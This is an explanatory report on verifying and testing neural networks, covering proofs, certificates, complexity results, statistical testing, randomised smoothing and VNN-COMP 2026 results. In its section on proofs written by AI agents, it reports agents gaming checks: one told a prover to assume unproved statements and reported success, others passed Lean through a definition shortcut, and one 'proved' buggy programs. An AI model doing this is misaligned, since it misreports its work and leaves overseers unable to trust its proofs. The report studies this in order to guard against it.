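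SobolBox, another competition entry, also works from samples. It searches for the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if no output in the range it found violates it. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". A provider could use them as test results but not as proofs.

A verifier that uses only boxes, without splitting, is sound but incomplete, because it would never settle whether y ≥ 0.7. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks. Once the verifier has fixed every unit as active or inactive, the network is linear in each branch, and a linear program gives an exact answer. Curved activation functions such as the sigmoid have no finite set of linear cases, so splitting may narrow the bounds without settling the question.

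Even with a complete verifier, a provider who stops the run after six hours can get an inconclusive result. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, point out that incomplete methods scale better to large networks but can raise false alarms. Some tools also offer statistical guarantees for networks too large for a proof. These guarantees rely on samples, so they belong with testing. Randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of an input, belongs there for the same reason.

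### Checking a proof without repeating the search

A proof that no counterexample exists is harder to check than a counterexample, and verifiers have bugs. One remedy is for the verifier to save a certificate that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes certificates as trees that copy the verifier's case splits, with a short contradiction at the end of each branch.

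For the sensor network, the tree has one split. In the branch x1 ≥ x2, the score is y = 1 − x1 + x2. Adding the limits x1 ≤ 0.6 and x2 ≥ 0.4 gives y ≥ 0.8, which contradicts the assumption that y < 0.7. The certificate only has to record which limits to add and the weight of each, which is 1 here. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a combination exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

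According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the certificate grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units. Even so, checking a proof is far simpler than searching for one. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that a mature verifier is so complex that proving it correct would be close to infeasible, whereas researchers have already built a proved-correct checker.

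A certificate would help an assessor who doubts the provider's verifier or lacks the computing power to run it. But the checker still needs the weights, because they appear in the equations it adds up.

### The network in the proof and the network in the device

A proof covers the formula that the verifier received. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to another format for the verifier, and run it on the device with a third program. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) warns that each conversion can change what the network computes, for instance by padding the edges of an image differently. The inputs can also differ from those the proof assumed. If engineers verify a dosing network with glucose in mg/dL and the device supplies mmol/L, a reading of 70 mg/dL arrives as 3.9. The proof is still correct, but it may not cover readings on that scale.

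Most verifiers use exact real numbers, but devices store a limited number of digits, so rounding can break a proven property. The sensor network satisfies y ≥ 0.8 in exact arithmetic but with no margin, so a rounding error on the device could produce 0.7999999. The property y ≥ 0.7 has a margin of 0.1, which is larger than any ordinary rounding error in so small a network. Providers should therefore prove a slightly stricter limit than they need, and run the device's own software on a sample of inputs to check that it matches the verified network.

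The competition organisers had the same difficulty judging results. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool might prove the exact property while another found a counterexample to a slightly loosened version. In 2026 a counterexample had to satisfy the input limits exactly.

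### How hard verification can get

Katz and colleagues stated that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, for every network. A fast method would also solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe to be hard.

The argument for hardness is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let an input of 1 mean "true" and 0 mean "false". The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) then equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 otherwise. A network made of such parts can check whether its inputs solve a puzzle with many conditions of this type, and deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is NP-complete.

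Sälzer and Lange found and closed gaps in both halves of the original proof. Katz and colleagues had argued that one can guess a counterexample and check it, but had not ruled out that every counterexample needs an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are active, which leaves a linear program that computers can solve quickly. It follows that if any counterexample exists, there is one of reasonable length. The other gap was in the puzzle encoding. Because inputs are real numbers, the network could accept in-between values that did not stand for any true-or-false solution. The repaired theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

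The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular network is hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange also proved that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. Only units that can switch between active and inactive within the input set matter. If x1 lay between 0.5 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.5, their difference would never be negative, both units in the sensor network would be fixed, and one pass would give the exact answer. Parameter counts are thus at best a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. A provider can make verification easier by choosing a network with fewer units or by proving the property over smaller input sets.

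The theorem limits testing too, because finding a counterexample is the same NP-complete problem. No fast adversarial attack is guaranteed to find every failure, unless all NP-complete problems turn out to be quickly solvable.

Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are harder to verify in theory because they accept text of varying length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that, for one commonly studied class, no program can always decide whether some input leads to a given output. The problem becomes decidable if the input length is limited, and it is NP-complete if that limit is of similar size to the rest of the problem. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) gives a matching result for transformers with finite arithmetic and two attention layers, the parts that let one position in a text draw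 on others. Proving that such a transformer never gives a certain output, for inputs up to a set length, is co-NP-complete, which means that an example of a violation is easy to check but proving that none exists is hard.

Finite arithmetic does not make verification much easier if input length is unlimited. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) considers a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts the problem among the hardest solvable with exponentially growing memory. The problem is this hard because a small transformer can count extremely high. In the paper's construction, the shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, while the transformer grows only moderately with n. For n = 6, that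 is more than 18 quintillion symbols.

No user will type a text that long, so the result has little bearing on a classifier that accepts at most 512 words. It also depends on transformers built to count, and Bergsträßer and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether training produces such compact solutions. These theorems do not rule out incomplete verifiers, which can prove some properties of some transformers. The 2026 competition included image transformers with about 70,000 parameters. Language models can have hundreds of billions, and a provider cannot realistically prove any interesting property of a model that size over all inputs.

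### What can be written as a property

Some requirements are extremely hard to specify. Bollig gives the example of an animal classifier, which is correct if it recognises dogs as dogs. Anyone who could specify exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need a neural network. Robustness and some kinds of fairness are easier to specify because they compare the network's answers with one another, which doesn't require a definition of a dog.

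Even these comparisons can be impossible to express in a tool's input format. Before 2026, the competition's standard format, VNN-LIB, could not express properties that involve running the same network twice. The requirement that more insulin must never raise the predicted glucose is one such property, because it compares two predictions. Version 2.0 can express these properties, and the 2026 competition included a similar benchmark for the aircraft networks.

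Some researchers also want proofs about a system's effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should have to demonstrate that AI systems above certain levels of risk or capability are safe, as operators of critical infrastructure do for their facilities. Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The vancomycin study is a small example, with a simple model of the body as its world model and a safe maximum concentration as its specification.

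Critics reply that many harms cannot be written as a property. For example, whether a chatbot's dietary advice to a person with diabetes is harmful depends on which medicines the person takes and how they understand the words, and no known formula over the text captures that. The developer could train another network to recognise harmful answers and prove that the chatbot never produces an answer it would flag, but the proof would inherit that network's mistakes. Dolcetti and colleagues, who support wider use of formal methods, also find properties harder to identify and formalise for generative models than for ordinary classifiers.

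Supporters can answer that a proof is valuable if it rules out a few severe harms, even if milder ones remain. They can also point out that testing relies on assumptions about the world too, because someone has to decide which patients and situations the test data should represent. With a written model, experts can at least read the assumptions and criticise them. For example, a pharmacologist could object that the vancomycin proof assumes a single volume of fluid.

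The critics' best response is that a proof can make a weak model look certain. If a patient's body distributes the drug differently than the model assumes, the concentration may exceed the safe maximum even if every step of the proof is correct. Only measurements in patients can show how often this happens, so the provider still needs empirical evidence for the model.

For a provider with one product, the value of a formal proof depends largely on whether the harm occurs through a quantity that the system measures or controls. An insulin overdose does, so the provider can set a limit on the dose and prove that the system never exceeds it. The harm from bad advice depends on what a text means, and critics of formal proof are largely right about such cases.

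Some properties are missing from a specification because nobody thought of them. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software and prove it correct with an automatic prover. In one program, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. The prover accepted every statement it had to check, because none of them required the formula to match the published standard. That requirement would have been easy to state. An ordinary compatibility test caught the mistake when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an independent implementation.

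### Proofs written by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents made proofs about ordinary software much cheaper. The prover in Philipp's project checked 49,280 statements, and Philipp estimates that the human supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. The estimate comes from a single comparison, in which about six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's work. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in a public benchmark using Lean, a proof assistant, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. It is still unclear how well this carries over to commercial code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

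Whole projects remain harder to verify than single statements. In *Vero* (2026), which tests whether agents can build complete verified software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the individual specifications but had a lower success rate on complete projects.

For a system that contains a neural network, these advances help most with the code and arguments around the network. An agent could now do much of the work that people did by hand in the vancomycin study to extend the result for one dose to a whole treatment. It could also prove that the device converts units correctly, or that a fail-safe rule for low glucose always overrides the network. Agents can also draft the formal properties, so stating twenty requirements instead of three takes less work.

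People still have to check what the properties mean, because agents sometimes find easier ways to get a proof accepted. In Philipp's project, an agent that could not prove some statements told the prover to assume them and reported success. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a group of agents in which 34 of 71 tasks passed the Lean checker through a shortcut in a definition. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) tested an agent that worked with a verifier without separate stages for formalising and proving. It "proved" 98% of a set of correct programs and also 98% of the programs with known bugs. An assessor could not use these results to tell correct programs from buggy ones, however carefully the verifier checked each proof.

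In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) proposes a stricter division of labour in which agents write all the code and proofs, a human reviews the specifications, and the software environment then blocks the agents from editing them. A solver's answer counts only if a separate checker, itself proved correct, accepts the solver's certificate. The method protects a specification from tampering, but Philipp acknowledges that it can also lock in a wrong one. A provider who uses agents should at least prevent the agent proving a property from changing it, and record who reviewed the property's wording.

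Agents have not made the search over a network's inputs fundamentally easier. Programmers usually have a reason for each part of a program, and a proof can follow those reasons. Trained weights offer no such reasons, so a proof about them mostly consists of bounds and case splits, and the complexity results apply to any method, including an AI system. The best evidence that agents can help with verifiers is vibecheck, which took second place in the 2026 competition. Two researchers created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Its developers say it combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound, and that only its fast branch-and-bound solver is "maybe new". Building a good verifier now takes less work, but vibecheck can also fail on a network with too many switching units.

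Agents might still shorten some searches, for example by suggesting better splits or helping engineers train a smaller network that does the same job. Such suggestions are safe to try, since a bad split wastes time but cannot make a false property true. Proof assistants can also check the results. TorchLean, which George and colleagues built in Lean, checks bounds that outside verifiers produce, although running the full branch-and-bound search inside Lean is still in progress.

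## What a set of tests establishes

When a proof isn't feasible, the provider has to rely on tests, and what it can conclude from them depends mainly on how the tester chose the inputs. A hundred thousand runs without a failure can be good evidence that failures are rare in ordinary use, but an attacker may still be able to cause one easily.

### Four ways of choosing inputs

Random sampling from the domain of use means drawing inputs with the probabilities they have in practice. For the dosing network, the tester could draw readings at random from the records of many wearers, or only from their readings below 70 mg/dL to concentrate on the dangerous cases. The tester can then estimate how often the network fails in use and calculate the margin of error. Drawing evenly from the permitted ranges does not give this estimate, because it makes a reading of 350 mg/dL as likely as one of 110, which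 is much more common in practice.

With synthetic corruption, the tester alters good inputs by a formula. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduces ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to a large collection of labelled photographs. For each type, the tester adds up the network's error rates over the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The network's score is the average of the 15 ratios. The score is useful for ranking networks but is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how often each corruption occurs in use.

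The choice of corruptions also affects the score. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls two corruptions overlapping if networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. A benchmark with many overlapping corruptions counts almost the same ability several times. A provider should therefore report results for each corruption and severity separately, and should also give error rates, not only the drop from clean performance. A network that goes from 20% errors on clean images to 50% on corrupted ones loses 30 points, while one that goes from 40% to 60% loses only 20, although it makes more errors on both kinds of image.

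Shifted data are real inputs from conditions that differ from those of the training data, such as a new sensor model or another country's hospitals. A test on shifted data establishes a result only for the condition tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that engineers could not use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Their example was operating systems, which fail far more often at some sites than at others. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, likewise tie each reliability claim for a self-driving car to an "operational slice", such as driving on dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second with one software version.

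In an adversarial attack, the tester searches for a failure. If the search succeeds, the result is a counterexample as conclusive as one from a verifier, but it does not show how often the failure would occur in use. If the search fails, the tester can conclude only that this particular attack found nothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Stronger attacks have later broken many defences that had withstood weaker ones.

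### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of the inputs that occur in use, and the tester draws n of them independently. Each input passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean result would be very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of a clean result is exactly 5%:

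(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, and about three billion to claim a rate below one in a billion.

If the provider of the insulin device had set a threshold of one dose in 100,000 low readings, it would need about 300,000 low readings without a dose. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 474,000 readings in total. The provider should decide before testing whether to allow these extra readings, because a tester who keeps adding readings until the result is good enough will sometimes pass a network that should have failed.

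In classical statistics, 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*). It does not mean that the rate is below the bound with 95% probability. A company that tests 20 inadequate versions of its network can expect up to one of them to pass by luck.

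Whether an error rate of one in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the device acts. If it makes a decision every five minutes, it makes about 105,000 a year, and about ten of those would be wrong for each wearer. At an error rate of one in a billion, 10,000 wearers would together get about one wrong decision a year.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use. Readings from ten volunteers who wear the device for ten days meet neither condition, because consecutive readings from one person are almost the same test and ten people cannot represent all wearers. The volunteers produce 28,800 readings, nearly as many as the rule requires for the claim of one in 10,000, but these may provide little more evidence than ten independent tests.

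*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) tries to account for dependence between test results by using a separate probability for a failure that directly follows another failure. Salako and Muhammad calculated that, if a very sceptical assessor has any doubt about independence, their confidence rises at first during a long run without failures and then falls towards zero. Such a run can also happen because conditions stayed easy, and the assessor gives that explanation more and more weight as the run continues. More data of the same kind will not help, so the provider should collect readings from more people and more varied situations.

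The count also starts again whenever the provider retrains the network.

### The argument about ultra-high reliability

In 1993, two pairs of researchers used this kind of calculation to argue that testing could not demonstrate the reliability that aircraft and similar systems require. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system whose allowed probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testing one copy of the system would take 1.1 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

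Requirements this strict can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend from six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another t hours without one.

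IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They thought this would rarely help, because most life-critical systems run fast. The insulin network is slow, though. It makes only twelve decisions an hour, and an ordinary computer could run a network that small perhaps a million times a second. At that rate, three billion runs would take less than an hour.

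The harder task is to find three billion realistic inputs and the correct answer for each. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and agreed that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment and about how answers are checked then matter more than the number of tests. For the rule that the dose is zero below 70 mg/dL, checking an answer is trivial. But nobody has billions of independent low readings on record, so the tester would have to simulate them, and the simulator could easily be wrong about a situation that occurs once in a million readings. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence the provider can afford to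 collect.

### What prior evidence adds

The sample-size rule leaves out what the provider knew before testing. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge by having the tester assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then update those probabilities with the test results. Few people can justify a complete set of probabilities, so Zhao and colleagues use a conservative version that needs only a few claims about the failure rate, mainly that it is at or below a goal ε with probability θ.

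Suppose the provider wants to show that the rate is below p. The conservative method picks the least favourable assumption that fits the statements. It puts the probability θ exactly at the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a bad network is hardest to tell from a good one. Each clean test makes the good case slightly more likely relative to the bad one. For small rates, the number of clean tests needed for a 95% probability is

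n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

where 19 stands for odds of 95 to 5. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars, with the fatality rate of American drivers in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, as p. A classical analysis by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, required 275 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million are enough. If the prior confidence is only 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million.

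The same formula works for the insulin network. For a claim of one in 10,000 and a goal of one in a million, the number of clean tests needed falls from 30,000 to about 7,500 if the prior confidence that the network meets the goal is 90%, and rises to about 52,000 if it is 10%. No amount of testing supports a bound below the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

Prior confidence can come from a proof. Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying the simple safety functions that surround a machine-learning component, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. A provider could verify a rule that blocks insulin at low readings, and then run fewer tests on the whole device. The level of prior confidence is hard to justify, however. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after 1,000 hours of testing, anyone who wants to claim a median of a million hours to the next failure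 essentially has to believe the claim already. An assessor should ask where the 90% came from, and the provider should show how the result changes if it is 50%.

Failure records also need to state the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad examined a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They considered an assessor who had seen about 900 billion correct decisions and then one failure. An assessor who knew the failure's type needed about ten trillion further correct decisions to become as confident as before, about a thousand times as many as one who knew only that something had failed. Leaving out the type therefore led to a more optimistic conclusion. For the insulin device, the provider should count unnecessary suspensions separately from doses given at low readings.

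Another reply to the 1993 argument is to release a system gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work in which a manufacturer starts with few vehicles and uses each period of safe operation to justify a somewhat larger fleet in the next. This limits the harm while evidence accumulates, but the first users still bear a risk that nobody has measured well.

### Sampling and attacking the sensor network

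The sensor network from the previous section shows how sampling and attacks differ. Its score is 1 minus the gap between two readings, each between 0.4 and 0.6, so it can fall to 0.8. Suppose a provider claims that the score is always at least 0.801. The claim is false only where the gap exceeds 0.199, which happens in two triangles at opposite corners of the input square that together make up 0.0025% of its area.

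A tester who draws pairs uniformly at random from the square will hit one of the triangles about once in 40,000 draws. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester needs about 120,000 draws. A tester who stops after 10,000 will miss the failure more than three times out of four.

An attack uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each input. Where x1 is larger than x2, the score falls if x1 rises or x2 falls. Suppose the attack starts at x1 = 0.52 and x2 = 0.49, where the score is 0.97, and changes each input by 0.05 per step. The first step leads to 0.57 and 0.44, where the score is 0.87. A second full step would leave the permitted range, so the attack stops at the edge, at 0.60 and 0.40. The score there is 0.80, which refutes the claim after two steps.

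The attack can also fail completely. If it starts where the two readings are equal, both hidden units receive exactly zero, and most software sets their gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to move in and reports no failure. Attackers avoid this by starting from several random points, but larger networks have many more places where following the gradient does not lead to a failure.

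The 0.0025% is a share of the square, not a failure rate in use. The failure may be much rarer, because two working sensors on the same body rarely differ by the largest possible amount, or much more common if one sensor tends to come loose during sleep.

### Estimating rare failures

Measuring the rate of rare failures takes even more runs than finding one. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), plain sampling needs about 10^(r+2) draws to estimate a probability of 10^(−r) to within 10%. For the false claim about the sensor network, that is about four million draws.

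Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, introduced a cheaper way for neural networks, based on a technique from the 1950s called multi-level splitting. It breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. For the sensor network, the tester starts with 1,000 random pairs and keeps the 100 with the lowest scores, which will be those below about 0.863. The tester copies these until there are 1,000 again and moves each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes the score back above 0.863. Of the new set, about a tenth score below 0.820. Two more rounds lead to 0.806 and 0.802, and about a quarter of the last set score below 0.801. The estimate is the product of these fractions:

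0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.000025, or 0.0025%

Every random move requires a run of the network, so this method needs only modestly fewer runs than plain sampling for a failure this common. The difference grows for rarer failures, because a failure ten times rarer takes only about one more round with this method but ten times as many draws with plain sampling.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal verifier had already determined whether each of 500 properties held, and 172 were false. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property found no violation of eight of the false ones. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per run, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Splitting also worked on an image network with about two million parameters.

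The method needs a stopping point in case there are no failures to find, so the tester sets a minimum probability below which the estimate counts as zero. An estimate of zero therefore does not prove that there are no failures. Webb and colleagues advise against relying on the method when there is an effective adversary, who needs only one failing input, however small the region of failures around it.

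*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns the estimate into a pass-or-fail test with a stated error rate. The user chooses a critical probability of failure and how often the test may wrongly pass a network that exceeds it. The algorithm starts with a few random inputs and repeatedly replaces the one furthest from failure. The network passes if a set number of replacements produces no failure. For a critical probability of one in ten billion and an error rate of one in 1,000, two inputs and 69 replacements are enough. At about 50 runs of the network per replacement, this takes fewer than 4,000 runs, whereas the sample-size rule would require about 69 billion.

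These savings depend on each replacement being independent of the inputs it came from. The error rate is exact only under that condition, which would strictly take infinitely many random moves. If failures occupy an isolated region that the random moves never reach, the test may pass a network that it should fail. A provider who uses the method should therefore first run it on properties that a verifier has already proved or disproved, as Webb and colleagues did, and record how often the test was right.

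*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset) uses the network's gradients, which the earlier methods did not use. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) also estimates the probability that a random perturbation causes a misclassification.

Importance sampling is another option if the tester has some idea where failures occur. For the sensor network, the tester could draw half of the pairs from the whole square and half from two tiny squares in the failing corners, each with sides of 0.01. About 25 of 10,000 draws would then be failures. Because this samples the corners about a hundred times too often, each failure counts as about a hundredth of one, and the estimate again comes to 0.0025%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes a method that uses a model that takes little compute to find where failures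 cluster, then calculates a high-confidence bound on their probability. Webb and colleagues avoided importance sampling because it works poorly with many inputs, so it suits a dosing network better than an image classifier.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses samples to obtain a guarantee against every small change to an input, including deliberate ones. Two earlier papers proposed the technique, and Cohen and colleagues proved the best possible guarantee for it in 2019. The technique replaces the network with a system that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

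Suppose that 99% of the noisy copies of an image get the label "car". In the worst case, the remaining 1% all lie on one side, beyond a flat boundary. A normal distribution has 1% of its mass beyond 2.33 standard deviations, so this boundary is 2.33σ away from the image. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary brings more copies over to the wrong side, but "car" keeps its majority until the image reaches the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is worse. The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

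R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where p is the share of copies with the winning label and Φ⁻¹ converts this share into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The radius measures the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to turn one pixel value from black to white, or to change 1,000 of them by about 0.03 each. It excludes much ordinary variation. For example, brightening every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 0.01 is a change of length 3.9, well over a radius of 1.16. A provider concerned about lighting therefore needs to verify a different property or use a different test.

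The system cannot compute p exactly, so it estimates a lower bound from samples. If all n copies get the same label, the bound is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted probability of error. This is the sample-size rule with α in place of 0.05. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and an α of 0.001, so even if all the copies agree, the radius for σ = 0.5 cannot exceed about 1.9. If a provider certifies 10,000 images at that α, up to ten of the certificates can be expected to be wrong.

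On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was correct and provably stable within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images. For a radius of 3, the best result was 12%, with noise so strong that accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction using 100 noisy copies of the image took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer for 12% of the images because the vote among the copies was too close.

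The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), which extends the method to predictors whose output is random, lists this among its limitations. A provider who certifies the smoothed version and then ships the original network to save computing time has no certificate for the product. A device that uses the smoothed version also needs a plan for inputs on which the classifier gives no answer.

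*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that smoothing works on any classifier because the proof uses only the network's outputs, and it proposes substitutes for the full certificate that need less computation. In practice, the network has to classify noisy inputs well, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply if developers trained it only on clean images. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the method to inputs that combine images with text.

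Some researchers prefer guarantees without sampling error. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such guarantees to models with billions of parameters by limiting how quickly the outputs can change with the input. This is a proof, but it requires a network designed for the purpose. *LipNeXt* also criticises smoothing as unsuitable for security-critical uses, because about one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong and each takes thousands of runs or more. The error probability is fairly easy to reduce. When all copies agree, lowering it from one in 1,000 to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. The number of runs is a more serious problem for a system that has to answer in a fraction of a second on a small chip.

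## Experiments that compare verifiers with attacks

The best public evidence on how much verifiers can prove, and how often an attack alone would have been enough, comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which verifiers work on the same problems on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A year later, eleven teams entered thirteen tools on 30 benchmarks (Ladner and colleagues).

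### The 2026 competition

Each case in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 cases on 467 networks. A second track had another 245 cases, from benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted for. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. In the main track, these ranged from 20 seconds per case for a sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image network. One benchmark in the second track allowed an average of an hour. Every tool ran on a single rented machine with either a GPU or 64 virtual processors.

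α,β-CROWN, a tool led from the University of Illinois that combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won both tracks. In the main track, it proved 1,982 properties (59%), refuted 1,182 (35%), left 208 open and gave one wrong answer. These shares slightly overstate its performance across the benchmarks, because almost a third of the cases come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and it settled all of them. It settled 91% of cases on the other 23 benchmarks.

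SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entry, runs a standard attack and then one round of bounds. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. A provider can find most of the available counterexamples with an ordinary attack, but needs a much better tool for proofs.

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the input violates the property, the other tool's proof was false. For most cases nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a proof counts as correct unless a competitor refutes it.

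Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The other seven gave 180 between them, including 94 from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum. These totals combine false proofs with counterexamples that failed the check. The difference matters to a provider because anyone can detect a bad counterexample by running the network once, while a false proof looks the same as a true one. NeuralSAT settled 89% of the sentence classifier cases correctly but scored zero on that benchmark because 86 of its answers were wrong.

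The oddest result came from a benchmark of small image transformers. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 cases at about a second each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 within the 100-second limit, and no other tool proved more than 111. The tools did not contradict one another, because those that failed to find a proof ran out of time. A counterexample was also unlikely to turn up, because the people who built the benchmark had removed every image on which a strong attack succeeded. They warn that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and on a set of larger image networks it proved only 35 properties against α,β-CROWN's 127. Its 200 proofs may be a real advance or the result of a bug, and the competition rules gave it full points either way. A provider with such a result should have a second verifier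 confirm at least some of the proofs, or obtain a certificate that a separate program can check. The organisers hope eventually to require certificates from every tool.

### Image networks, transformers and chatbots

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on seven benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
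| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
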